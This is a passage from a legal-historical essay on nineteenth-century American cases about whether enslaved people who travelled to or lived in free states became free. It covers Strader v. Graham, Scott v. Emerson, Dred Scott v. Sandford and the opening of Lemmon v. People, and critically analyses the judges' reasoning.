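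The argument from reciprocity had probably also weakened. Mills had warned in 1820 that Indiana might seize travellers' slaves if Kentucky did not respect its law. After *Aves* in 1836 and New York's repeal of its nine-month allowance in 1841, southern judges could see that free states were withdrawing protection from visiting slaveholders anyway, so they had less to gain by recognising freedom gained in the North. This does not answer Mills's main point, that an owner's right, once ended, needed a law to revive it.

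The Missouri State Archives attribute the change in Missouri to pro-slavery judges who had won election to the state's Supreme Court by the 1850s and wanted to align Missouri with the states further south. *Winny* and *Rachael* were still the law in Missouri when Dred and Harriet Scott first sued in 1846.

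## Return to a slave state: Strader v. Graham

*Rankin v. Lydia* concerned a woman whose owner had settled in Indiana, so Kentucky's judges did not have to rule on someone who had spent only a night in Ohio before returning. The leading case on such short trips, *Strader v. Graham*, was a dispute between a slaveholder and the owners of a steamboat. The three men whose freedom was at issue took no part because they were in Canada by then.

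### Three musicians and the steamboat Pike

Dr. Christopher Graham ran a house for visitors at Harrodsburg Springs, Kentucky. He held George, Henry and Reuben as slaves, and they waited in the dining room and played music for his guests. In August 1837 he placed Henry and Reuben, then in their late teens, with a Louisville bandleader named Williams to improve their playing. The permit he signed, printed in the report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Strader et al. v. Graham* (1851), let Williams take them to Cincinnati, to New Albany, Indiana, or as far south as New Orleans. Graham took no payment except their board and clothing. He wrote that they were "slaves for life" and that he trusted them completely.

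Williams took them once to Cincinnati, once or twice to Madison, Indiana, and two or three times to New Albany, according to the Kentucky judge Marshall (not Chief Justice John Marshall) in *Graham v. Strader & Gorman* (1844). They played at balls and other entertainments, then returned to Louisville. One witness said George had been with them in Cincinnati and Madison, but Judge Marshall found no proof that Graham had ever let George leave Kentucky.

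Graham later took the men back from Williams. Outside the resort's season he stationed them in Lexington. They found work playing in nearby towns and gave him what they earned beyond their expenses. Late in January 1841 they boarded the steamboat *Pike* at Louisville with their instruments and music books. The boat carried them to Cincinnati, and from there they escaped to Canada. By then they had been back in Kentucky for between two and four years, depending on the account of the case. Graham spent at least $700 trying to recover them but failed.

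### Why the boat owners argued that the men were free

Under a Kentucky act of 1824, a captain who took a slave out of the state without the master's permission had to compensate the master, and a court could sell the boat to raise the money. An act of 1828 made the boat's owners liable too. Graham sued Jacob Strader and James Gorman, the Ohio citizens who owned the *Pike*, and later added its captain, John Armstrong.

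The boat owners first relied on the permit of 1837. The Louisville Chancery Court accepted this defence for Henry and Reuben, and a jury awarded Graham $1,000 for George alone. On appeal, Marshall rejected the defence. The permit, which nobody on the *Pike* had seen, authorised Williams to take the two men with him but did not allow them to travel by themselves. It had also lapsed when Graham took them back.

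Their other defence was that the men were already free. The acts protected owners of slaves, so if the earlier visits to Ohio and Indiana had freed the men, Graham had lost no slaves when they sailed to Cincinnati. Graham's lawyers objected that a right to freedom was personal, and that a steamboat company could not claim it for men who had never claimed it themselves. The Kentucky court could have decided the case on that ground, but it chose to consider whether the visits had freed the men.

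It then sent the case back for a new assessment of damages covering all three men. The jury could consider the men's musical skill and learning, and whether the liberties Graham allowed them had lowered their value by making them restless and more likely to escape. Graham won $3,000, and the Court of Appeals upheld the award in 1847.

### Short trips under Kentucky law

Marshall kept the distinction from Lydia's case between inhabitants of free territory and people passing through or sojourning there. He was willing to assume that an Ohio court would protect a visiting slave who wanted to stay, so an owner who took a slave across the river risked losing the slave permanently. But if the slave made no claim in Ohio and returned to Kentucky, the relation between owner and slave under Kentucky law was "the same as if they had never gone."

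Henry and Reuben had worked for pay on free soil, which might have freed them in Missouri, as in Julia's case. But that ruling relied on a ban on such hiring in the Illinois constitution, and nobody had shown Marshall a similar provision in Ohio or Indiana. He reasoned that an owner who collected pay for a slave's work was exercising his ownership and so could hardly be surrendering it. That makes sense if the question is what the owner intended, but it is a poor answer to whether he broke Ohio's ban on slavery, because Ohio prohibited profiting from a slave's labour.

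The court gave its fullest account of the rule in *Collins v. America* (1849). Collins held a woman named America as a slave in Kentucky, and she had helped bring up his daughter. In 1844 he twice let her go to Hillsborough, Ohio, where the daughter lived and had fallen ill. Each visit lasted about two weeks or less. America later sued for her freedom, and a jury found for her.

Chief Justice Marshall ordered a new trial. He held that the length of a stay mattered only as evidence of its purpose. If Collins had sent America to make her home in Ohio, she became free when she entered the state and remained free after she came back. If he had sent her to help his daughter and then return, she was still a slave. Marshall gave a practical reason for this rule. Kentucky bordered free states for hundreds of miles along the Ohio River, and under the jury's rule an owner would lose a slave by sending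 him across for a bucket of water or to put out a neighbour's fire.

He also compared America to a runaway who reached Canada. Canadian law treated the runaway as free, yet nobody supposed that a Kentucky court would have to free him if someone brought him back. One weakness of this comparison is that the runaway's owner had never agreed to the journey, whereas Collins had sent America to Ohio himself. Southern courts that recognised freedom gained in the North had usually relied on the owner's consent.

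Marshall left open whether Kentucky would respect an Ohio judgment that had freed a visitor, and what would happen if a free state passed a law expressly against bringing slaves in.

### What the Supreme Court decided and what Taney added

The boat owners took their case to the U.S. Supreme Court. Under section 25 of the Judiciary Act of 1789, the Court could review a state judgment only if it depended on certain questions of federal law. The boat owners argued that the judgment against them did, because Kentucky's judges had refused to give effect to the Northwest Ordinance.

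In 1851 the Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, with no dissents, so Graham kept his $3,000. The justices did not decide whether Henry and Reuben had been free in Cincinnati or whether Kentucky had been right to treat them as slaves afterwards.

Chief Justice Roger Taney's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless made two broader statements. The first was that every state could determine the status of people domiciled there unless the federal Constitution limited its power, which it did not do here. After the men returned to Kentucky, their condition "depended altogether upon the laws of that state", and Ohio's laws could not influence it.

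Taney's second point was that the Northwest Ordinance was no longer in force. He had already said that the Ordinance, even if in force, could have no effect outside the territory it governed, which was enough to decide an appeal from Kentucky. He added that the Constitution had superseded it. Congress had re-enacted its provisions in 1789 for as long as the region remained a territory, and after that they survived only where the new states had adopted them. If the Ordinance still bound Ohio and Indiana, he reasoned, they would be inferior to the older states, and the Supreme Court would have to supervise their internal affairs.

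Two justices objected to what he said about the Ordinance. John McLean thought the Court had no jurisdiction because Ohio had put the ban on slavery into its own constitution with the approval of Congress, and from then on a claim to freedom arose under that constitution. He called anything further about the Ordinance "extrajudicial", meaning the Court had no need to say it.

John Catron agreed that the antislavery article had lapsed as a federal rule, but he did not want to rule on the other five, especially the fourth, which kept the rivers leading to the Mississippi and the St. Lawrence open to everyone. State courts had treated that article as binding for thirty years, and this case did not involve it. Neither justice objected to Taney's statement about Kentucky's power over status.

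A dictum is a remark that a court's decision does not require, and later courts need not follow it. Wiecek, in his encyclopedia entry *Strader v. Graham*, classes the statement about the states' power over status as dictum too. That label fits less clearly here than it does for the statement about the Ordinance. The Court had no jurisdiction because no federal law governed the men's status after their return, which nearly implies that Kentucky law did.

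Taney's statement did not require slave states to reject freedom gained in the North. Kentucky could keep freeing people like Lydia, and Missouri could keep following *Winny v. Whitesides*. But either state could change its rule, and in Taney's view a person who then lost in the state's highest court could not ask the Supreme Court to correct the result. Taney relied on *Strader* six years later in *Dred Scott*.

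### The argument for reattachment

Reattachment is the doctrine that slave status revives, or was only suspended, when the person returns to a slave state. Its English source was *The Slave, Grace* (1827), which, as Keyser explains in *Primary Source* (2020), American defenders of slavery used in the 1840s and 1850s as an answer to *Somerset*. For Kentucky, the argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Slavery depends on the law of each state, and no state's law has force outside its borders.
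2. Ohio can therefore prevent an owner from controlling a slave in Ohio, but it cannot determine that person's status in Kentucky.
3. Comity does not require Kentucky to apply an Ohio law that would deprive Kentuckians of what Kentucky treats as their property.
4. An owner who sends a slave to Ohio for a short visit does not give up his rights under Kentucky law.

A slave who comes back from such a visit is therefore a slave in Kentucky. Shaw also started from the first premise when he freed Med in Boston, and the Kentucky judges quoted his remark that a slave who returned willingly had not changed status.

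Judges disagreed about the person's status while in the free state. On one account, Henry and Reuben became free in Cincinnati and slaves again in Louisville. In Kentucky's *Strader v. Graham* (1847), Marshall complained that people had attributed this view to his court, and insisted that the court had never conceded that the men were free at any time. In his view, the owner temporarily lost the legal means of controlling them but kept his right to them.

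The result for the three men was the same under either account, but the second was easier to defend. Judge Mills had held in Lydia's case that no Kentucky law turned a free person into a slave. If the men had been free for one evening in Cincinnati, Kentucky would have needed such a law to hold them as slaves afterwards.

### The argument that freedom is permanent

Walter Jones, counsel for the boat owners, asked by what law a man who was free in Ohio could become a slave again elsewhere. This was Mills's argument from Lydia's case. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's report, Jones called it "a monstrosity in morals and in law" to say that a man whom the law had freed could make himself a slave.

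On this view freedom is like a marriage, which continues after a couple leaves the state where they married. The comparison answers the second premise but not the third, since a state may refuse to recognise even a marriage if it objects strongly enough. But Kentucky could hardly say that freedom itself was contrary to its policy, because it recognised the freedom of people whose owners had settled in Ohio.

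Supporters of reattachment often stressed that the slave had come back voluntarily. This argument was weak for Henry and Reuben, who had travelled with a man Graham had told to bring them home if they disobeyed. Jones's side also cited a Louisiana decision that a slave "has no will" and so could not consent to serve in a free state. If so, it is hard to see how a slave could consent to return to slavery.

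Graham's counsel, John Crittenden, also the U.S. attorney general, concentrated on the consequences. Crittenden said that if Jones was right, the Ohio would become like the Styx, the mythical river of death that nobody could cross twice. He did not believe that Congress had passed the Ordinance to "catch up a wandering fiddler" on his way to a ball.

### The opposite result in Ohio: Anderson v. Poindexter

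In 1837, Ohio's Supreme Court had avoided deciding whether slaves became free on entering the state. James Birney, convicted of harbouring a runaway, argued that they did, but the judges reversed his conviction only because the indictment was defective (Kimbler 2010). The court later ruled on short visits in a case about unpaid debts.

John Anderson of Kentucky held Henry Poindexter as a slave and sent him into Ohio several times on business, and Poindexter came back each time. In 1848 Anderson agreed to free him for $400, and Poindexter and several other people signed promissory notes for the money. They did not pay, and Anderson sued on the notes in Ohio. *The notable Anderson vs. Poindexter Ohio slave case*, a dealer's description of a newspaper report, mistakenly says Anderson sued to get Poindexter back.

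As in *Strader*, the defendants in *Anderson v. Poindexter* tried to avoid paying by arguing that Poindexter was already free. If his earlier errands in Ohio had freed him, Anderson had sold him a freedom he already had. Judge Bowen agreed, holding that Poindexter became free when he first entered Ohio with his master's consent and that going back to Kentucky could not undo this. He quoted Mills's remark about Kentucky's "noxious atmosphere", so an Ohio court was using a Kentucky precedent against Kentucky's own rule on short trips.

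Bowen's second ground was that a slave could not make a binding contract under Kentucky law, even for his own freedom, so the notes were void if Poindexter was still a slave. Anderson would have lost either way, so the court could have ruled for the defendants without deciding whether Poindexter was free.

Judge Swan's concurring opinion in *Anderson v. Poindexter* explained why a visit of any length was enough to free a slave. In Massachusetts and England, a slave could resist an owner because no law supported the owner's claim. Ohio's constitution expressly prohibited slavery, so Swan thought it ended the relation immediately, without a court ruling. He reasoned that treating Poindexter as a slave whose bondage was only suspended would allow a mild form of slavery in Ohio. Even the legislature had no power to allow that, so judges could not do so as a courtesy to Kentucky.

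Swan then reversed the Kentucky argument. If Kentucky could say that Ohio only suspended an owner's rights, Ohio could say that Kentucky only suspended a free man's rights while he was there. He even quoted a summary of *Collins v. America*, according to which comity does not require a state to violate its own policy to enforce another state's laws.

He did not claim that Ohio could free Poindexter in Kentucky, and he accepted that Poindexter had been a slave there under Kentucky law. He cited *Strader* for the Supreme Court's refusal to settle such conflicts between states. The two states therefore agreed that each could apply its own law in its own courts, which is why they reached opposite results on similar journeys. Reference works usually date the Ohio decision to 1856, but the catalogue entry for Bartley's *Opinion by Bartley, Ch. J., in the Supreme Court of Ohio* dates it to May 1857.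 Both Swan and the judges he was answering already had *Dred Scott* to consider.

Ohio's rule gave limited protection to someone who went back to Kentucky and later ran away. Swan reported that some slave-state courts treated such a person as a fugitive, even in the free state whose law had freed him, because his status under the federal fugitive clause depended on the law of the state he had fled. Graham could have tried to reclaim George, Henry and Reuben in Cincinnati on that theory, even if they had become free on an earlier trip, but he could not use the clause in Canada.

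## Dred Scott: years of residence that did not count

Graham's musicians had crossed the Ohio to play at balls, while Dred Scott lived on free soil for almost six years and his wife Harriet for more than four. When the Scotts sued in St. Louis in 1846, their claim was routine under Missouri law, but it took eleven years to decide. Both Missouri's judges and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that their years on free soil did not make them free.

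### From Fort Armstrong to St. Louis

Dred Scott was born into slavery in Virginia around 1800. Peter Blow brought him to St. Louis by 1830, and John Emerson, a doctor, bought him there. In November 1833 Emerson went north to his first post as an army surgeon and took Scott with him. The dates below come from the Missouri State Archives' *Missouri's Dred Scott Case, 1846-1857*.

| Dates | Place | Length of stay |
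|---|---|---|
| December 1833 to May 1836 | Fort Armstrong, Rock Island, Illinois (free state) | 2 years 5 months |
| May 1836 to April 1838 | Fort Snelling, Wisconsin Territory (free territory) | 1 year 11 months |
| April to September 1838 | Fort Jesup, Louisiana (slave state) | 5 months |
| September to October 1838 | St. Louis, Missouri (slave state) | A few weeks |
| October 1838 to May 1840 | Fort Snelling | 1 year 7 months |
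| From 1840 | St. Louis and nearby | Permanent |

At Fort Snelling in 1836 or 1837, Scott married Harriet Robinson, a teenager enslaved by the federal Indian agent, Major Lawrence Taliaferro. Taliaferro, who was also a justice of the peace, performed a civil ceremony, which was unusual for enslaved people. At some point Emerson became Harriet's owner too.

In October 1837 the army sent Emerson south. The upper Mississippi was already freezing, so he left by canoe, and the Scotts stayed behind to work for other people at the fort. They joined him in Louisiana the next spring, at his request. That autumn they travelled back to Fort Snelling with Emerson and his new wife, Irene. On the way, Harriet gave birth to a daughter, Eliza, aboard the steamboat *Gipsey* north of Missouri. A second daughter, Lizzie, was born later at an army post in Missouri.

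The federal courts worked from a shorter version of this journey. Lawyers for both sides signed a statement of facts in which the family left Fort Snelling for Missouri in 1838 and stayed there. It omitted Louisiana and the second stay at Fort Snelling, so the justices had about four years on free soil to consider instead of six.

### The precedent and the first trials

The Scotts' best precedent was *Rachael v. Walker*, because Rachel's owner had also been an army officer at Fort Snelling, and the court had ruled that his orders did not excuse him for holding her there as a slave.

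Rachel's owner was already on free soil when he sent to St. Louis for her, whereas Emerson took Scott along when he first reported for duty, a difference that might have helped the Emersons. But Emerson acquired Harriet at Fort Snelling, and in October 1838 he took the family north from a slave state. David Hall, one of the Scotts' lawyers, added that Emerson had chosen to leave Scott in free territory when he moved to Louisiana.

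Dred and Harriet Scott each filed a petition on 6 April 1846 against Irene Emerson, by then a widow. They lost the first trial because the jury had no valid proof that Mrs. Emerson claimed them as slaves. Samuel Russell, a grocer, testified that he had hired the Scotts from her, but he admitted under questioning that his wife had made the arrangement.

A fire, a cholera outbreak and a crowded court calendar delayed the second trial until January 1850. Mrs. Russell then supplied the missing evidence, and the jury freed the family. Mrs. Emerson appealed, and both sides agreed that the result in Dred's case would also decide Harriet's, although nothing suggests that Harriet ever lived in Illinois.

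The Missouri State Archives report that three judges agreed in 1850 to reverse the verdict and overturn the old decisions. One of them, William Napton, was to write the opinion, but he put it off while he waited for a book. In August 1851 Missouri held its first election for the court, and voters removed Napton and one of his colleagues. Appointed judges had therefore decided to abandon the residence rule before an elected court announced it.

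### Scott v. Emerson

In March 1852, the Missouri Supreme Court decided *Scott v. Emerson* by two to one, with Judge William Scott writing for the majority. He began with comity, reasoning that the states were foreign to one another in their domestic law, so an Illinois ban on slavery had force in Missouri only if Missouri chose to recognize it. He said the same of an act of Congress for governing a territory. He found it "a humiliating spectacle" for a state's courts to confiscate the property of its own citizens because a foreign law required it.

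He also asked how short a stay could free a slave under the old rule. Free soil surrounded Missouri on almost three sides, and an owner near the border might send a slave across it to look for stray horses or cattle. Earlier judges had held that two days' hire in Illinois could free a slave. If two days were enough, he asked, why not one day, or six hours? He thought that, as far as Missouri was concerned, six hours of slavery on free soil was as great an offence as twelve months.

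In making this argument, he ignored a distinction his own court had already drawn. Since *Julia v. McKinney*, Missouri's judges had protected travellers who stayed no longer than their journey required, so a man who fetched a lost horse and came straight home would probably have been safe. Some close cases were hard to decide, but a stay of several years was clearly longer than a journey required.

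Judge Scott next reasoned that Emerson had not consented to his slave's freedom, because Emerson had gone where the army sent him. Rachel's owner had made the same argument and lost, but Judge Scott did not mention her case. To support reattachment, he cited *The Slave, Grace*, Shaw's remarks in *Aves* and the Kentucky decision about Graham's musicians. He described the Kentucky case as one in which an owner had let a slave go to Ohio "for a temporary purpose".

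He openly gave a political reason for the change. "Times now are not as they were," he wrote, because a "dark and fell spirit" about slavery had taken hold of individuals and whole states. He argued that Missouri should do nothing to gratify it. He ended by suggesting that God had used slavery to bring Africans into civilisation, which was irrelevant to whether Emerson had lost his rights in Illinois.

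Hamilton Gamble, apparently the same Gamble who had argued against Rachel as Walker's lawyer, dissented in *Scott v. Emerson*. He gave the example of people freed by a Missouri slaveholder's will. If they later moved to a slave state that did not allow emancipation by will, nobody would suppose that they became slaves again. Gamble argued that an owner who took a slave to live in Illinois had likewise voluntarily ended his rights as owner, because he was bound to know what the Illinois constitution provided.

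The comparison is inexact because a person who frees slaves by will intends to free them, and Emerson plainly did not. But Gamble said that he would have followed the old decisions even if he had doubted them. Missouri's judges had repeated the rule from 1824 to 1837, and courts in Louisiana, Mississippi, Virginia and Kentucky had ruled the same way. He wrote that the principles had not changed, though public feeling about slavery might have. On Emerson's military orders, he simply cited Rachel's case.

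### A new suit and Taney's three reasons

After *Strader*, the Scotts had little hope of getting the U.S. Supreme Court to review the Missouri judgment, so their new lawyer, Roswell Field, filed a new suit in a federal trial court in November 1853. Federal courts could hear disputes between citizens of different states. Field presented Dred Scott as a citizen of Missouri and sued Irene Emerson's brother John Sanford (misspelled "Sandford" by the court reporter), who lived in New York and now claimed to own the family. The trial judge followed *Scott v. Emerson* and told the jury that the law favoured Sanford.

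The Supreme Court ruled against Scott by seven votes to two on 6 March 1857. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, Chief Justice Taney gave three reasons why Scott could not sue in a federal court:

1. A Black person whose ancestors had come to America as slaves was not a citizen under the Constitution, even if that person was free.
2. Congress had no power to ban slavery in the territory around Fort Snelling, so living there had not freed Scott.
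3. Living in Illinois had not freed him either, once he was back in Missouri.

If Scott was still a slave, he was not a citizen of Missouri, so Taney treated the last two points as further reasons to dismiss the case.

Taney claimed that no state had counted Black people among its citizens when the Constitution was adopted. McLean, in *Justice McLean dissenting*, answered that Black men had been citizens and voters in New England at the time. That history makes Taney's claim very hard to defend. McLean thought that any free person with a permanent home in a state counted as a citizen for the purpose of suing in federal court.

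On Scott's residence in the territory, Taney reasoned that the Constitution recognised slaves as property, which the Fifth Amendment protected. An act that deprived a citizen of his property merely because he had brought it into a particular territory could "hardly be dignified with the name of due process of law". Taney therefore held the act of 1820 void, and on his reasoning Scott would still have been a slave if Emerson had intended to settle at Fort Snelling for good. McLean replied that the act, which the House of Representatives had passed by 134 votes to 42, had prohibited slavery without confiscating anything, as the Northwest Ordinance had done.

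This part of the decision weakened Harriet's claim more than Dred's. Without the act of 1820, Fort Snelling was not free soil, and on the agreed facts she had lived nowhere else that could have freed her. Lizzie had never been on free soil, so her claim depended entirely on her mother's.

### Two years in Illinois

Taney's ruling about Congress did not settle Dred Scott's claim based on living at Rock Island, because Illinois was a state and its own constitution banned slavery. Scott had lived there for more than two years. Taney nevertheless kept his discussion of this claim "very brief," as he had promised.

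Taney wrote that *Strader* had established that the law of the home state determined whether a slave was free after returning from a free state. Scott's status therefore depended on Missouri law. Scott's lawyers accepted that Kentucky law had kept the musicians in *Strader* in slavery, but they argued that Missouri law was different and had made Scott free on his return. Taney answered that, whatever Missouri's judges had once thought, they had now "firmly settled" that Scott was still a slave.

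Taney supported the first step by saying that Scott was a slave when he entered Illinois, that Emerson held him as one there, and that he came back still a slave. This assumes part of what Scott denied. Emerson did treat him as a slave at Rock Island, but Illinois prohibited that, and it is unclear why breaking the law should have let Emerson escape its effects.

Taney also objected to how Scott had brought his case to the Court. The Court could not have reviewed the Missouri judgment directly, and Taney thought it would be improper to reach the same result through a second suit on the same evidence.

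### Nelson's narrower opinion

Justice Samuel Nelson of New York agreed that Scott had lost but did not decide the larger questions of whether a Black man could be a citizen and whether Congress could ban slavery in a territory. The Court had at first been inclined to decide the case this way. During the winter of 1856–57, the southern justices decided to rule on the larger questions too, for reasons that remain unclear.

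In the U.S. Supreme Court report, Nelson mainly argued that the states stood on an equal footing. Scott was free in Illinois because Missouri's slave law had no force there and Illinois refused to extend it comity. But Illinois law had no force in Missouri either, and Missouri could likewise refuse it comity. Nelson also applied this reasoning to Fort Snelling. Even if Congress could ban slavery in a territory, its ban could not operate inside a state. Otherwise, he warned, Congress could establish slavery in a territory, and a person enslaved there would remain a slave after moving to a free state.

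The two refusals are less alike than Nelson suggested. Illinois could free Scott just by declining to help his owner, but by Judge Mills's reasoning in Lydia's case, Missouri needed a law to enslave him again. Nelson avoided this difficulty by assuming that Scott's original status had never changed.

Scott's lawyers also relied on Huber, as the Missouri court had done in *Winny*. Nelson replied that Huber meant a person's status under the law of their domicile, and that Scott's domicile had always been in Missouri. Emerson had gone to each post under orders, for an uncertain period, and the army could recall him at any time. Nelson thought it obvious that such an officer did not make his permanent home at the fort.

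That was probably right about Emerson, who had repeatedly asked the army to send him to St. Louis. But Missouri's earlier judges had not required domicile. Nelson claimed that in all but two of the eight earlier cases, Rachel's and Vincent's, the owner had moved to free soil for good. He seems to have missed at least Ralph's, and in *Wilson v. Melvin* the court had expressly treated the owner's domicile as irrelevant.

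### The question Nelson left open

Near the end of his opinion, Nelson left open whether a slaveholder, as a citizen of the United States, had a right of transit with a slave "into or through a free State" on business, or while exercising a federal right or carrying out a federal duty. He wrote that the answer depended on the rights that the Constitution secured to citizens, and that the Court would be prepared to decide the question when it arose. Justice Robert Grier agreed with Nelson's opinion on the questions it discussed.

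Nelson called this transit, but his wording covered more than passing through. It would include a Virginia merchant who spends three weeks in New York buying cloth, who is a sojourner there on business, and an army surgeon carrying out a federal duty at a northern fort.

Nelson's reservation was also hard to reconcile with the rest of his opinion. He had said that each state was supreme over slavery within its borders, except where the Constitution restrained it, and this allowed Missouri to disregard Illinois law. A constitutional right to bring slaves into free states would be such a restraint, and it would bind only the free states. Abraham Lincoln observed that the ruling raised doubts about whether even free states could ban slavery, according to Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford*. McLean took the opposite view of transit. He wrote that Illinois let slaveholders pass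 through with their slaves, and he supposed that this was a matter for the state alone.

### McLean on precedent

McLean considered Rachel's case the same as Scott's in every respect. He argued that the family was free under Missouri's settled law when they returned to the state, and remained free until two judges changed that law in 1852. He counted this period as fourteen years, starting from 1838, and it was still twelve years if counted from the family's final return in 1840.

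He contrasted this with Louisiana, where the legislature had ended the residence rule with a statute that applied from the time it took effect. He wrote that it would be "singular if a freeman could be made a slave" at a judge's discretion, whatever a legislature could do.

When a court overrules a decision, it generally treats the old rule as a mistake from the beginning, which would mean that the Scotts had never been free. McLean accepted this theory but said that it did not fit, because Missouri's judges had refused to go on recognising the old law because of the excitement over slavery, without finding that their predecessors had misread it. This fairly describes the passage about changing times in Judge Scott's opinion, although he had also criticised the old cases in principle.

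McLean had recent authority from the Court itself. In *Pease v. Peck*, it had said that federal judges need not follow a state court's latest decision if that decision broke with a long, consistent line under the influence of "an excited public opinion". Grier wrote that opinion, but he was now content to follow *Scott v. Emerson*. Nelson answered that all courts change their opinions, and that Missouri's judges had applied the new rule in two more cases since 1852.

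McLean also wrote that, under the decision, a slaveholder could keep people in bondage in Illinois for as long as it suited him, then take them home by force or otherwise, and Missouri law would protect him. He noted that there was no evidence the Scotts had returned voluntarily.

### Curtis on military posting and the marriage

Benjamin Curtis, the lawyer who had argued for Aves in Boston, wrote the other dissent. He argued that a person's status depends on the law that last rightfully fixed it, and that a place could not rightfully fix the status of people who were on a journey or had come for a definite temporary purpose, such as health, curiosity or occasional business. Curtis thus kept the exception for sojourners that he had asked Shaw to make. Under his rule, Henry and Reuben would probably have remained enslaved after a concert in Cincinnati.

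Curtis denied that Emerson was this sort of visitor. The test was ordinarily domicile, and Curtis thought that an army officer could acquire a domicile at his post. If an officer expected to stay indefinitely, brought his family, set up a household and kept no home elsewhere, the chance of new orders would not prevent the post from becoming his domicile. Residence was some evidence of domicile, and Emerson's intention was a question for the jury, but the trial judge had not let them consider it.

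A jury that heard about Emerson's requests for a transfer might well have agreed with Nelson, but Curtis had another argument. Emerson was an officer of the United States living on land that the United States governed, so nobody could call him a foreigner there. Curtis reasoned that if Congress had validly banned slavery in the territory, the ban applied to Emerson and to the man he held as a slave, and every state had to recognise the result.

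Curtis then turned to the Scotts' marriage, which apparently nobody had mentioned to Missouri's judges. The parties agreed that Emerson had consented to it. A marriage that is valid where it takes place is valid everywhere, but a slave in Missouri had no legal rights as a husband or father. If the Scotts became slaves again when they returned to Missouri, their return would have ended their marriage and made their children illegitimate. Only free people could make this contract, so Curtis thought an owner who consented to it had given up his claim as effectively as he could. He added that a Missouri law undoing the marriage would violate the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts.

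But owners in slave states often allowed slaves to marry without supposing that this freed them, and Emerson may have given it no more thought than they did. Curtis could reply that the law of the territory determined what Emerson had consented to, whatever he privately believed. Missouri's judges had said much the same about Mrs. Carrington in Julia's case.

Both arguments required a valid ban on slavery at Fort Snelling, so neither could succeed if Taney was right that Congress had no power to impose one. Curtis defended the ban at length. He said much less about Rock Island, where Scott's claim did not depend on Congress.

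### Whether the Illinois ruling followed from Strader

Taney treated *Strader* as having settled Scott's claim based on Illinois, but the Court had decided in *Strader* only that it could not review Kentucky's judgment. That limit applied to state judgments, and Scott's case came from a federal trial court, whose judgments the justices could review in full. McLean dismissed everything in *Strader* beyond the ruling on jurisdiction as remarks without authority.

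He was perhaps too quick. The Court could not review Kentucky's judgment because Kentucky law governed the men's status after they returned. If that principle was sound, the length of the stay made no difference. Ohio law had no force in Kentucky after the men spent one evening in Cincinnati, and on the same reasoning, Scott's two years at Rock Island did not help him show that Illinois law controlled his status in St. Louis, Missouri.

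Length of residence did matter under the home state's own law. Kentucky's judges distinguished the musicians' short trips from Lydia's years of residence, and nothing in *Strader* suggested that such years did not count. That idea came from *Scott v. Emerson*, so Taney's conclusion depended on whether a federal court had to accept the Missouri judges' 1852 decision about people who had returned by 1840.

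McLean had the better argument. The Court had already made an exception to following state rulings when a state court suddenly reversed itself under public pressure, and Judge Scott had written in his opinion that he was responding to such pressure. Nelson could say that federal judges who choose among a state's decisions give the state two sets of law, one in its own courts and another in federal court. That is a real problem, and a good reason to follow most state rulings.

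Curtis conceded that Missouri could have ruled against Scott on a narrower ground. He might not have objected if its judges had held only that Emerson never acquired a domicile in the territory, without considering his indefinite stay or the marriage. Such a ruling would have been close to Kentucky's. But Curtis read Judge Scott's opinion as applying even to owners who had moved permanently to a free state.

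### What happened to the Scotts

Irene Emerson had by then married Calvin Chaffee, an abolitionist congressman from Massachusetts. He learned only in February 1857 that his wife owned the Scotts, whose case was the most famous slave case in the country. After the decision he transferred the family to Taylor Blow, one of Peter Blow's sons, because only a citizen of Missouri could free a slave there. Mrs. Chaffee agreed on condition that she receive the wages the Scotts had earned over the previous seven years, about $750.

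Blow freed the family in the St. Louis Circuit Court on 26 May 1857, before the judge who had presided over their victory in 1850. Dred Scott became a hotel porter and delivered the laundry that Harriet took in. He died of tuberculosis in September 1858, according to the Missouri State Archives. Harriet died in June 1876 at the home of Lizzie, who had married and had two sons.

In 1862 Congress ignored the ruling on the territories and banned slavery in all of them. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in 1865, and in 1868 the Fourteenth made nearly everyone born in the United States a citizen. No amendment addressed what Taney had said about Illinois, but by then no slave states remained to return to.

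## Passing through New York: Lemmon v. People

In March 1857, Justice Nelson wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court would be prepared to decide whether slaveholders had a right of transit through free states. A suitable case, Lemmon v. People, was already in the New York courts. Unlike Dred Scott, who had lived in Illinois for more than two years, the eight people in Lemmon had spent one night in New York, and the woman who claimed to own them had come there only to change ships.

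### Eight people in Carlisle Street

In the autumn of 1852, Jonathan and Juliet Lemmon of Bath County, Virginia, were moving to Texas with eight people whom Juliet had inherited as slaves. The official report of *Lemmon v. The People* (New York Court of Appeals, 1860) names them as Emeline, Robert, Amanda, Nancy, Ann, Edward and two called Lewis. According to Gordan, they were a man, two women and five children, aged between two and twenty-three. New York was well out of their way, but ships sailed from there to most American ports, so the Lemmons took the steamer *City of Richmond* from Norfolk to New York, expecting to find a ship to Texas.

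They arrived on the evening of 5 November and lodged at a boarding house at 3 Carlisle Street. The next day Louis Napoleon asked for a writ of habeas corpus. According to the report of the Superior Court of the City of New York, he stated that the eight wanted their freedom and that he had been unable to reach them to have them sign a petition. He also alleged that Lemmon was a slave trader who meant to sell them in Texas. A constable brought the eight before Justice Elijah Paine the same day.

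Lemmon denied that he was a trader or that his wife meant to sell anyone. He answered that she was in transit between two slave states, had landed out of necessity, and would stay no longer than she had to. The lawyers for the eight, Erastus Culver and John Jay, a grandson of the first U.S. chief justice, demurred, meaning that they accepted the facts in Lemmon's answer but argued that these facts gave him no right to hold anyone. Paine therefore had only questions of law to decide.

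### The exemption for travellers and its repeal

New York's statute had reached its final form in three steps. In 1817 the legislature prohibited anyone from bringing a person held as a slave into the state "on any pretence whatever", and declared free any slave who entered in breach of the ban. It then made several exceptions, one of which allowed non-residents visiting or passing through New York to bring slaves and take them away again, as long as no slave stayed more than nine months. Culver told Paine that the legislators had been thinking of Saratoga Springs, a summer resort.

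People did gain their freedom under the nine-month limit. Lucy Brown's owner took her to New York while it was in force, and she lived there for more than a year. According to a note in the Superior Court report, the Louisiana Supreme Court later held that this residence had made her free.

In 1830 the legislature re-enacted these rules in the Revised Statutes. Section 1 contained the ban, section 6 the exemption for travellers, and section 7 an exemption for families who lived in New York for part of each year. Section 7 would have helped Pierce Butler, who lost Ben in Philadelphia because he kept a house there as well as plantations in the South. A new section 16 made every person "brought into this State as a slave" free unless the statute authorised the entry.

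In 1841 the legislature repealed sections 3 to 7, which included both exemptions, and left sections 1 and 16 in force. An exception for runaways, whom federal law required the state to give up, also survived.

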